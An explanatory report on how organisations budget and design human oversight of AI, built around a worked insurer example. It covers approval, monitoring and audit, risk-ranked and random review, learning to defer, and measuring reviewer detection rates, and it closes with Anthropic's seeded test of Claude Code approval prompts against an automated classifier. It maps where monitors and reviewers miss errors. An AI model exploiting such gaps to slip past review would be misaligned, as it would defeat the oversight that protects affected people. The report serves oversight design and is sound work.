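# Human oversight budgets for high-stakes AI: the cost of review and responsibility for outcomes

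## What human oversight of AI means and what it costs

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to check, correct or stop what an AI system decides or does. For example, a hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a day. The system gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 a day, and each wrong decision does £3,000 of harm, either to a customer with a valid claim or to the insurer. A person can check a decision before it takes effect. Each check takes six minutes and costs £6, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions they see. Later the system improves and gets only 0.2% wrong, or 20 decisions a day. All results calculated from this example are illustrative.

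Checking all 10,000 claims would take 1,000 hours a day. At seven hours of review per person, that requires about 143 people and costs £60,000 a day, not including cover for holidays and sickness. The insurer can double the number of claims its system decides by paying for more computing capacity, but to check them all it would have to find, hire and train another 143 people, which takes longer.

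The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants thought their usual way of validating models would not last with the spread of generative systems and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software). Participants also saw agents as a challenge to keeping a person in the loop, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms have an interest in lighter procedures, so their opinions are better evidence of where oversight is under strain than of what to do about it.

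An organisation that cannot check everything an AI system does has to decide how much to check. Its oversight budget is the money, staff time and delay it accepts to have people check the system.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must approve a decision or action before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene, although somebody may study the results later.

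A claims handler at the insurer is in the loop if they read every refusal before the letter goes out. A team is on the loop if it watches the refusal rate on a dashboard and can halt the system when the rate jumps. Staff are out of the loop if letters go out without review or monitoring and the insurer learns of a mistake when a customer complains. One organisation can use all of these at once, for instance by approving small payouts automatically and sending large refusals to a person for review.

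People oversee AI through approval, monitoring or audit, which differ mainly in timing. Approval happens before a decision takes effect, so it can prevent harm altogether, but every decision has to wait for a review. Monitoring happens while the system runs. One person can cover thousands of decisions, but is more likely to notice a shift in the pattern than a single bad refusal, and some harm will be done before anyone reacts. An audit is a structured examination of a system or its records against stated criteria, usually by someone who does not run the system. It comes too late to help the customers whose files it examines, unless the insurer reopens their claims.

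Monitoring also depends on having a working means of stopping the system and knowing how to use it. In *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), the professional association ISACA reported that 56% of the more than 3,400 people it polled in IT audit, governance, security and related jobs did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident.

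People can also approve an output without really reviewing it. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper distinguishes people who reason about the work from people who look at an output and click to approve it. A process diagram shows both as the same step. At the insurer, one reviewer might spend six minutes on the policy and photographs while another spends ten seconds on the system's recommendation, and the records would show both as approvals.

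### What makes a setting high-stakes

The case for paying for human oversight depends on how much harm one wrong decision can do (severity) and whether anyone can undo that harm, how soon and at what cost (reversibility). If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a stolen bicycle, it can pay a month later and apologize. If it wrongly refuses emergency accommodation after a house fire, a later payment cannot undo the weeks the family spent without a home.

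The number of people affected matters more with software than with human staff, because software repeats a fault in every similar case. Suppose the system handles 10,000 claims a day and misreads a clause that appears in one claim in a hundred. It will make 100 mistakes on the first day and 3,000 in a month. A claims handler who misread the same clause and worked through 70 files a day would make fewer than one mistake a day, and a colleague might well correct the misunderstanding within the week. A setting can therefore be high-stakes even if each error is modest, when errors are numerous and hard to trace.

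### The parties

The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system. The deployer, here the insurer, is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. One company can be both, but often is not. In a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026, systems from outside suppliers made up 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that, for such systems, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Much of what a deployer knows about its system's errors may therefore come from the provider.

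Within the deploying organization, the reviewer checks individual decisions or actions. The accountable owner is the named person who must answer for the system's results and has the authority to change or stop it; at the insurer, this might be the head of claims. The affected person, whom the decision concerns, usually has no say in how much review the insurer pays for, and may bear most of the harm when it pays for too little.

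Responsibility, accountability and liability for an outcome are different things. People are responsible for an outcome if their choices brought it about, so others may fairly praise or blame them for it. A person or organisation is accountable if they have a duty to explain the outcome and put it right, and liable if the law requires them to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

Organisations are often vague about all three. In the ISACA poll, 28% of respondents said ultimate responsibility for harm from AI would lie with the board or executives, 18% with the chief information or technology officer and 13% with the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. UK regulators have been clearer about the responsibility of the organisation as a whole. Legal 500 reports that four of them said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deployer's responsibility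 to follow the rules.

### What an oversight budget pays for

Reviewer time is the most visible part of oversight, and growth alone can reduce the time each case gets. If the insurer's claims double to 20,000 a day and it keeps the same 143 reviewers, the time for each claim falls from six minutes to three. This happens even though a human still reviews every claim, the staffing budget has not fallen, and no manager has approved the cut. The social psychologist Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that scarce time and productivity targets push people from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. His article is about government offices and gives no figures, but the mechanism would work the same way in a claims department.

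Review also delays decisions. With 100 reviewers instead of 143, the insurer would clear 7,000 claims a day and add 3,000 to the queue, leaving 30,000 customers waiting after ten working days. Someone will then propose that any claim still in the queue after two days should go through automatically. No human would have looked at those claims, and the insurer would probably record the change as a customer-service improvement. Managers feel similar pressure over the approval of whole AI projects. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, of whom 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI initiatives. Of those, 91% also wanted approval, monitoring and control to become more effective. The survey was published with commentary from the consultancy Avanade and is best treated as vendor research.

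Training has to cover the subject (here, insurance policies and claims) and how the system tends to fail. Spatola wants it to cover how people make decisions with a machine's advice, as well as how to use the tool. This part of the budget shrinks when experienced reviewers leave and their replacements get only an hour's introduction to the software, even though the training record still shows everyone as trained.

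Reviewers also need a screen that puts the evidence next to the recommendation, a log of what the system did, and a way to reverse or halt it. A routine software update can remove some of these tools. If it moves the claimant's photographs to another application, the reviewer spends part of the six minutes looking for them. Logs can also record less than managers suppose. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports another survey best treated as vendor research, with comments from an executive at the security company Illumio. In that survey, 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers claimed to see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

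A less obvious harm of review is the false override, in which a reviewer reverses an AI decision that was correct. Before review, 9,800 of the insurer's 10,000 daily decisions are right, and if reviewers reversed 1% of those, they would create 98 wrong decisions a day. An organisation that wants reviewers to disagree with the system has to tolerate some false overrides. If it counts reversals against reviewers in their annual appraisals, even without announcing a change in policy, they learn to approve, and justified reversals disappear along with mistaken ones. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser whom TechTarget interviewed, similarly says that nobody will press the red button to stop a system if doing so brings a penalty.

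The last part of oversight is keeping up the ability to do the work without AI. Reviewers can judge a claim because they, or the people who taught them, once decided claims from scratch. The insurer could set aside 1% of its claims for people to decide unaided. At an assumed half-hour each, those 100 claims would take 50 hours a day, or about seven people, and would look like waste on an efficiency report. The insurer can cut this work simply by leaving vacancies unfilled. Spatola reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Rehiring people with the skill can be expensive. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, describes senior staff who lost their jobs and now supervise the software as contractors, often at a higher rate. Hers is an opinion piece and does not count how many companies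 have done this.

An organisation can notice such cuts only if it recorded what it meant to provide. If the insurer never recorded that a review should take six minutes, nobody can show later that it fell to three. Some organisations never made such a record. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises findings that the FCA published in October 2026. The FCA found that some firms had started using AI tools before they set up governance, and that when risks emerged there was no clear route for escalating them or challenging decisions. Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

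### How common human review is

The best independent evidence on how much organisations let AI do alone is the Bank of England and FCA survey. 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the figures for those 105. About 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to use them in the coming year, to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

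The 22% is not the share of firms that require human review, because the categories overlap and a person still makes the decision where an agent only supports it. The 46% is harder to interpret because a firm that lets an agent act within rules may or may not have someone watching. Although 94% of the firms had AI policies or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring. None of these percentages measures how many firms let agents act without monitoring them, which is the combination to worry about.

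The survey describes only the participating firms, not the whole sector, as Legal 500 notes. A share of firms is also not a share of decisions, since the ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of all the high-materiality systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also gives a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but that was 2% of AI uses rather than of firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that nothing changed.

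Outside UK finance, the evidence is weaker. In the ISACA poll, 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said humans step in only on an alert. The remaining responses included 20% who did not know. Respondents were individuals reporting on their employers. The question also covered AI actions in general, so someone whose organisation reviews only its few consequential actions could truthfully have chosen an answer that describes less oversight. S&P Global (2026), a commercial research company, likewise found that the most common arrangement was for AI to inform decisions while people stay involved.

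Public commitments to human oversight are much rarer. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), 12.4% of 2,972 companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, while 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee. The figures come from company disclosures, so the 12.4% excludes companies that review their AI's decisions without disclosing it, and may include companies whose policy has little effect on the work.

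Surveys by companies that sell AI advice or security products suggest far more delegation. In the Illumio-linked survey, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of at most 9% for UK financial firms, although EY covered more kinds of organisation and its "material" decisions include much more than payments, trades and customer outcomes. EY's results on monitoring are closer to those for UK financial firms than one might expect, with 52% of respondents having live monitoring of most or all of their agents.

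## When a review is worth its price and which decisions to review

How much review an organisation should pay for depends on how often its system is wrong, how much harm an error does and how many errors its reviewers catch. None of these surveys collected those figures. An organisation that has them can work out what a single review is worth and compare that with the price.

### The value of one review

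An AI system's decision has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong decision causes a loss L if it takes effect. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L.

If the decision is wrong, a reviewer catches it with probability q, the detection rate, so the expected loss from errors falls to p·(1−q)·L. If the decision is right, which has probability 1−p, a false override happens with probability f and causes a loss H, which adds (1−p)·f·H. The review itself costs c. Reviewing the decision is cheaper than leaving it alone when

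p·q·L − (1−p)·f·H > c

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents on average, minus the harm that the reviewer causes.

We first assume that the insurer's reviewers never reverse a correct decision, so f = 0. At a 2% error rate, a review costs £6 and prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × £3,000 = £36 of harm on average. Reviewing all 10,000 claims costs £60,000 a day and prevents £360,000 of harm by stopping 120 of the 200 errors. After the error rate falls to 0.2%, a review still costs £6 but prevents only £3.60 of harm. Reviewing every claim no longer pays, because it would still cost £60,000 a day but would stop only 12 errors and prevent £36,000 of harm.

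The break-even error rate is c/(q·L), here £6/£1,800, or one wrong decision in 300. The insurer only needs to know whether its error rate is above or below that. If reviewers caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even rate would be one in 150. The insurer therefore has to measure q, the share of errors caught, for its own reviewers and claims, and it should include harm to customers in L as well as its own losses.

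Some claims can be much riskier than the 0.2% average. Suppose the insurer has a risk score that ranks claims by how likely the decision is to be wrong, based on factors such as missing documents, the type of damage and the system's confidence. If the riskiest tenth contains 70% of the errors, those 1,000 claims include 14 of the day's 20 errors. Their error rate is 1.4%, so reviewing one is worth £25.20. The other 9,000 claims contain six errors, so reviewing one is worth about £1.20. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth takes 100 hours a day, or about 14 people instead of 143, and prevents £25,200 of harm for £6,000.

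False overrides matter most where errors are rare. Suppose reviewers reverse 0.5% of correct decisions and each reversal does £500 of harm. Because nearly every decision is correct, these reversals reduce the value of a review by about £2.50 at any of the error rates in the example.

| Claims that people review | Error rate | Harm prevented per review | Net value if f = 0 | Net value if f = 0.5% and H = £500 |
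|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, before the system improves | 2% | £36.00 | £30.00 | £27.55 |
| All claims, after it improves | 0.2% | £3.60 | −£2.40 | −£4.90 |
| Riskiest tenth, after it improves | 1.4% | £25.20 | £19.20 | £16.74 |
| Other nine tenths, after it improves | 0.07% | £1.20 | −£4.80 | −£7.30 |

On the low-risk claims, false overrides do £2.50 of harm per review and reviewers prevent only £1.20, so review would make matters worse even if it were free. If people reviewed every claim after the improvement, they would stop 12 errors a day and create about 50 new ones. The new errors do less harm, so the reviewers would still prevent about £11,000 more harm than they caused, but they would cost £60,000. The break-even error rate rises from one in 300 to about one in 212.

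### Spending a fixed number of reviewer hours

The insurer may not have enough reviewer hours to do every review with a positive net value. To choose among them, it can estimate the net value of reviewing each claim, v = p·q·L − (1−p)·f·H − c, and divide it by t, the minutes the review takes. It then sorts the claims by v/t, highest first, and reviews them in that order until the hours run out or v falls to zero.

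Dividing by minutes matters when some reviews take much longer than others. Suppose the decision on a commercial fire claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error would do £9,000 of harm, and a review takes 45 minutes and costs £45. With f = 0 again, the review has a net value of £63, compared with £19.20 for an ordinary claim in the riskiest tenth. But reviewing the fire claim yields only £1.40 per minute, while reviewing the ordinary claim yields £3.20. In 45 minutes a reviewer could check seven or eight such ordinary claims, for a total net value of about £144, so the fire claim belongs lower on the list.

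The cut-off is the value per minute of the last claim that fits into the available hours. Multiplying it by 60 gives roughly what one more reviewer hour would add. With 50 hours a day, the insurer can review half of the riskiest tenth of claims, and another hour would cover ten more of them for a net gain of £192. With 100 hours, it can review the whole tenth, so the next hour would go to low-risk claims, where it would prevent £12 of harm and cost £60. A real risk score would decline gradually instead of dropping at one point, and so would the value of an extra hour.

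The value of another hour also shows whether hours are in the right department. If another hour is worth £192 in household claims and £80 in motor claims, moving an hour from motor to household gains £112, and moving more hours is worthwhile until the two values are equal. Managers who have already paid for the hours can leave the wage out of c, which raises the value of every review by £1 for each minute it takes and doesn't change the order of the list.

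### When the queue fills up

So far c has covered only the reviewer's time, but a review also delays the customer and everyone behind them in the queue. Queues form well before reviewers reach full capacity, because claims arrive unevenly and reviews vary in length. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and random review times, the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its review is s/(1−u), where s is the average length of a review and u is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. With six-minute reviews, a claim takes 12 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, an hour at 90%, two hours at 95% and ten hours at 99%. A large team sharing one queue would have much shorter waits at the same load, but its waits would also grow without limit as arrivals approach capacity.

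*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company, covering 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

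Careful review became slower. Among changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth once took at least 63 hours from the first saved edit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because a growing share of changes skipped this slower review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

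The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. The company may have given up reviews of little value, or the damage may take longer to appear, for example as code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. They studied one company, with a public target and no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools, so the surge may be smaller elsewhere. An organisation that has already ranked its cases can at least drop the least valuable reviews first when a queue builds up.

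### Learning when to defer

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out how the cut-off should move as the queue grows. In its model, an AI system answers a stream of questions and can pass any of them to a human expert. Researchers call this problem learning to defer. Earlier methods mostly learned a rule from a fixed set of past cases and assigned a fixed penalty to using the expert. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers the related problem of sharing tasks among several agents with workload limits. It also describes most methods that account for workload as offline, meaning that they do not learn while in use.

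The expected cost of accepting an AI answer is the probability that it is wrong times the loss from an error. The best policy is to defer the question to an expert when that expected cost exceeds the cost of deferring, which is the expert's fee plus the expected rise in future costs from making the queue one case longer. A longer queue makes deferring more expensive, so fewer answers are doubtful enough to justify a review. Suppose that on a busy afternoon each extra review at the insurer caused £12 of harm by making other customers wait longer. A review would then cost £18 instead of £6, and the break-even error rate would rise from one in 300 to one in 100.

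The organisation doesn't know at first how accurate the system is at each level of confidence. It finds out only from the cases it defers, and only once an expert has finished with them. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues handles this in four steps:

1. For each confidence level, count the completed reviews, N, and the share of AI answers that the experts found correct, â.
2. Compute a deliberately low estimate of accuracy: the lowest value a, at or below â, for which N·kl(â, a) ≤ log T + log log T. Here T is the total number of rounds, in each of which at most one case arrives, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly an accuracy of a would fit the results so far. A level with no completed reviews gets an estimate of zero.
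3. Use these low estimates and the present length of the queue to compute the cost of deferring one more case.
4. Defer the case if its expected loss from an error, again using the low estimate, exceeds that cost. Otherwise accept the AI answer. Update the estimates whenever an expert finishes a review.

The low estimates make the algorithm defer more at the start, when it has little evidence, and less as correct answers accumulate. The usual measure of such a method is its regret, the extra cost compared with a policy that had the true accuracies from the beginning. With K confidence levels and T cases, regret grows no faster than K·log T if every accuracy is clearly above or below the cut-off, and roughly as √(K·T) in the worst case. Either way, the extra cost per case shrinks towards zero as T grows. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

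The experiments simulated 100,000 questions at a time, with an expert who finished a review in 35% of rounds. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Small language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as the confidence measure. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement predicted accuracy reasonably well, and a simple rule that assumed the measure was accurate generally did about as well as the algorithm. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement was almost useless for predicting accuracy, and the simple rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm.

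The experts in this model are always right, so q is 1 and f is 0. An organisation with fallible reviewers would have to assume a smaller benefit from deferring, and its estimates of the system's accuracy would include the reviewers' mistakes. The advantage over methods that ignore the queue disappears when experts can answer every question before the next one arrives.

### Reviewing part of a decision

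A reviewer can also check just one part of a decision. At the insurer, a person might judge whether the photographs fit the claimed cause of damage and leave the policy dates to the system. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask which parts, or factors, should go to a person when an AI system has already assessed all of them.

Under a linear model, their rule scores a single factor by multiplying the variance in human judgments of it that the AI assessment does not predict by the square of the weight that this unpredicted part has in the outcome. A constant bias in the AI assessment doesn't affect the score. If the system always values damaged carpets 10% too high, the insurer can correct for that without a human review.

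The team tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. It divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. Three language models scored the papers on every aspect, and statistical models combined these scores with human judgments on selected aspects to predict the average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. With AI scores from GPT-5-mini alone, the average prediction error was about 0.70 points. It fell to 0.481 with human judgments on all ten aspects, and to 0.475 with AI scores plus human judgments on three aspects chosen by the rule. With the other two language models, using three aspects gave errors within 0.013 points of those from the full human review. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger than the rule did. Choosing the two aspects where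 the AI and the human seemed most likely to disagree gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger.

The rule chose the same three aspects, evidence, originality and significance, for every paper. A fixed checklist of those three therefore did just as well, and the study gives no evidence that choosing aspects separately for each paper would help.

The human judgments also came from old reviews. A language model extracted them from the text of the same reviews that supplied the scores to be predicted, which probably makes the results look better than they should. When the judgments came from one reviewer and the score from the others, three aspects still recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement from a full set of human judgments. This is fairly reassuring about the ranking of aspects, but no reviewer in the study worked from a shortened list.

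Tan and colleagues don't claim that hours were saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper however many questions follow. Reading time would also limit savings at the insurer. If reading the file takes four of the six minutes and ten judgments take the other two, cutting the judgments from ten to three saves 1.4 minutes.

### Errors that the ranking misses

A risk score that relies on the system's own confidence will miss confident errors. In the MedMCQA experiment, when all 20 of a model's answers to a question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger of two language models and 68% for the smaller. Ranking by confidence would have put those questions last for review.

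Six of the day's 20 errors are in claims that the insurer's score doesn't select for review, and reviewers miss an average of 5.6 more in the riskiest tenth of claims. So an average of 11.6 errors take effect each day, even though the review programme easily pays for itself. With f = 0, reviewing the riskiest tenth pays as long as it contains more than a sixth of the errors. If it contained only a fifth, review would still prevent £7,200 of harm for £6,000, but reviewers would stop just 2.4 of the 20 errors. A positive return on the reviewed claims is therefore weak evidence that the score is good.

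The ranking also treats every error as a separate event, which is wrong for a repeated fault like the misread clause. Suppose that fault arrives with an update and affects 100 claims a day, all scored as safe. Catching the first error is worth far more than £3,000, because it can lead the insurer to a fault that does £300,000 of harm a day. The value assigned to each claim doesn't include that benefit. Tan and colleagues point out that exposure to such faults grows as humans do a smaller share of the work.

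Nobody knows p for rare catastrophes. If a decision has a one-in-a-million chance of a £30 million loss, a £6 review is worth £18 and pays for itself. If the chance is one in ten million, the review is worth £1.80 and does not. The insurer's records cannot settle which rate is right, because both would still be plausible after 100 days and a million claims without a catastrophe. Savings on other claims also cannot make up for a loss that bankrupts the insurer or an error that kills someone. It is safer to list the kinds of decision that could do such harm and have a person review every one, whatever the score.

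The peer review study had a smaller version of this problem. Its rule never selected ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so the human judgments hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which factors a person must always assess, such as safety or legal compliance, and take them out of the ranking. In their tests, always including ethics added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points.

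Ranking claims by risk can also widen differences in error rates between groups of customers. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims come from people writing in a second language, and the system gets five of those wrong and 15 of the others. The error rate is 0.5% for the smaller group and 0.17% for the larger, a threefold difference. Now suppose the riskiest tenth of claims contains 13 of the larger group's 15 errors but only one of the smaller group's five, perhaps because the risk score was trained on past claims in fluent English. After review, 7.2 errors remain in the larger group and 4.4 in the smaller, which are error rates of 0.08% and 0.44%. Review has cut total errors by 42%, but the smaller group's error rate is now 5.5 times the larger group's.

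The insurer would miss this if it looked only at the total. Tan and colleagues recommend checking each group's error rate and the share of its cases sent to people. Ranking by money can have a similar effect. If L is just the sum in dispute, a £300 claim from someone with no savings ranks below a £3,000 claim from someone who would hardly notice the loss.

### Why some reviews must be random

When people review only the claims that look risky, they get almost no information about the rest. Suppose the system gets 5% of decisions wrong on a new type of claim, far above the break-even rate. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors will more likely than not find none in the first 20 claims they review. If the insurer then marks the type as safe and stops reviewing it, it will never collect the evidence to correct the mistake.

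Saketos and colleagues saw the same failure when they replaced the low estimates in their algorithm with plain averages. The low estimates prevent this failure early on, but the model treats accuracy at each confidence level as fixed. At the insurer, accuracy may change with any software update or new kind of policy. The insurer therefore has to keep reviewing some of the claims that are scored as safe, and to choose them at random, because any other selection method could consistently miss certain errors.

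Suppose the insurer reviews a random 1% of its 9,000 low-risk claims each day, or 90 claims. The reviews cost £540 and directly prevent about £108 of harm, so they lose money by the formula for a single claim. In return for the other £432, the insurer gets information. If the update that misreads 100 claims a day goes live, reviewers have a 45% chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. This assumes that reviewers don't misread the clause in the same way, and that whoever finds the first mistake looks for others like it.

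Because the insurer picks these claims at random, it can also use them to estimate how many errors the rest contain. One error found in a 1% sample represents about 100 errors, or about 167 after allowing for the 40% that reviewers miss. But one error is far too few for a reliable estimate, and the insurer has to check more claims when errors are rarer.

It also has to divide these checks among different types of claim. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a budget for human answers, or labels, among many quantities that an AI system can predict cheaply but imperfectly. The aim is to estimate averages, such as the defect rate in each part of a service, rather than catch individual errors.

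Let A be the variance in the human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI prediction. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is A/n. If w is the importance of a quantity and c is the price of one label, one more label reduces the weighted error by about w·A/(c·n²) per pound. The best division of the budget makes this reduction per pound equal for all quantities, so n should be proportional to √(w·A/c). Ye and colleagues call this a cost-adjusted Neyman rule, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

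The square root spreads checks more evenly than ranking individual claims would. Suppose one type of claim has an error rate of 2% and another 0.2%, both types are equally important, and the insurer has no useful AI prediction of which decisions are wrong. A is then p·(1−p), where p is the error rate. A is nearly ten times as large for the first type, but that type should get only about three times as many checks. Other things being equal, a type that costs four times as much to check as another should get half as many checks.

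Since A is initially unknown, the method of Ye and colleagues starts with three labels for each quantity. It then estimates A for each, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and buys the next label where the estimated gain per pound is highest. In simulations with 100 quantities, it matched the accuracy of a uniform division with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On real data from 68 survey questions, with human answers and AI predictions of them, it saved at most 4.5%. The savings were larger when the team made the questions differ more in importance, price and difficulty.

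The uniform division was more accurate on the survey when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, mainly because of the yes-or-no questions. When the answers so far were nearly all the same, the method estimated a low variance and requested few further labels while its estimate was still poor. The insurer could easily run into this problem, because the first few checks on almost any type of claim will find no errors. It would be wise to set a minimum number of checks for every type before using the results to allocate the rest.

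## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The insurer's 60% detection rate is an assumption, and most of the results so far depend on it. The real rate varies with the reviewers, the screen they use, their workload and the kinds of mistakes the system tends to make. A figure from another company, or from before the last software update, may therefore be badly wrong.

### Measuring the detection rate

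The quickest method uses seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. The insurer takes closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong decision to each, mixes them into the queue and counts how many of the wrong decisions reviewers reverse. The software must hold back any seeded claim that a reviewer approves so that no wrong letter goes out.

If reviewers catch a fraction q of n seeds, the margin of error is about 2·√(q(1−q)/n). If they catch 60 of 100 seeds, the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. If they catch 240 of 400, it probably lies between 55% and 65%. Seeding one claim in a hundred would give the insurer's 143 reviewers about 100 seeds a day in total, enough for a rough estimate of the team's rate after one day. A single reviewer would see fewer than one a day and would need more than six months to reach 100.

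Seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are. Staff who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones, so it is safer to copy errors the system has made. Seeding may also keep reviewers more alert than the real errors alone would. After the insurer's system improves, for example, seeding one claim in a hundred raises the share of wrong decisions in the queue from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of claims again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the second reviewer finds 50 wrong AI decisions and the first had caught 30 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%. This method uses real errors, but it takes a lot of work. At a 2% error rate, a second reviewer who also catches 60% of errors has to decide about 4,200 claims to find 50, which takes 2,100 hours at half an hour per claim. At a 0.2%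 error rate, it takes 21,000 hours.

A reviewer's detection rate can be estimated as the share of errors found by a second reviewer that the first also caught, but this estimate is too high if both tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy and any reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and any reviewer catches 25%. The true detection rate is 60%, but the errors the second reviewer finds are mostly easy, so the first will have caught about 80% of them.

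Later outcomes, such as appeals, complaints and reopened claims, reveal some errors that both reviewers missed, including kinds that nobody thought to seed. But they arrive late and underrepresent overpayments, because an overpaid customer is probably less likely to complain than one whose valid claim was refused. If reviewers catch 120 of the day's 200 errors and only 20 of the other 80 are ever discovered, the apparent detection rate is 120/140, or 86%, while the true rate is 60%. The insurer could track the rate with seeded errors and use complaints and an occasional blind review to check that the seeded errors resemble the system's real ones.

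### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations already record how often reviewers reverse the AI, but this override rate alone is not enough to work out what share of errors reviewers catch. The override rate is p·q + (1−p)·f, where p is the system's error rate, q is the detection rate and f is the rate at which reviewers override correct outputs. Different detection rates can therefore produce the same override rate, depending on p and f.

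Suppose the insurer's reviewers correctly reverse 12 of 10,000 decisions in a day. If the system is wrong 0.2% of the time, they catch 60% of its errors and miss eight. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they catch 6% and miss 188. The override rate is 0.12% in both cases, but the remaining harm is £24,000 a day in the first and £564,000 in the second. A minimum quota of overrides would not help, since reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

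### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running many of these commands. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks commands and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes. The company was testing its own product and published the results to justify the new default.

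Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure is as ambiguous as the insurer's override rate. The company therefore ran what amounts to a seeded-error test, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing harmful. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

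The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, who may have differed in other ways unless the command's timing was randomized.

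The checker let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A reviewer's overall detection rate can therefore greatly overstate what the reviewer adds after software has removed the most recognisable errors. A reviewer who saw only the commands that the checker flagged as doubtful might be more attentive, but the experiment did not test that.

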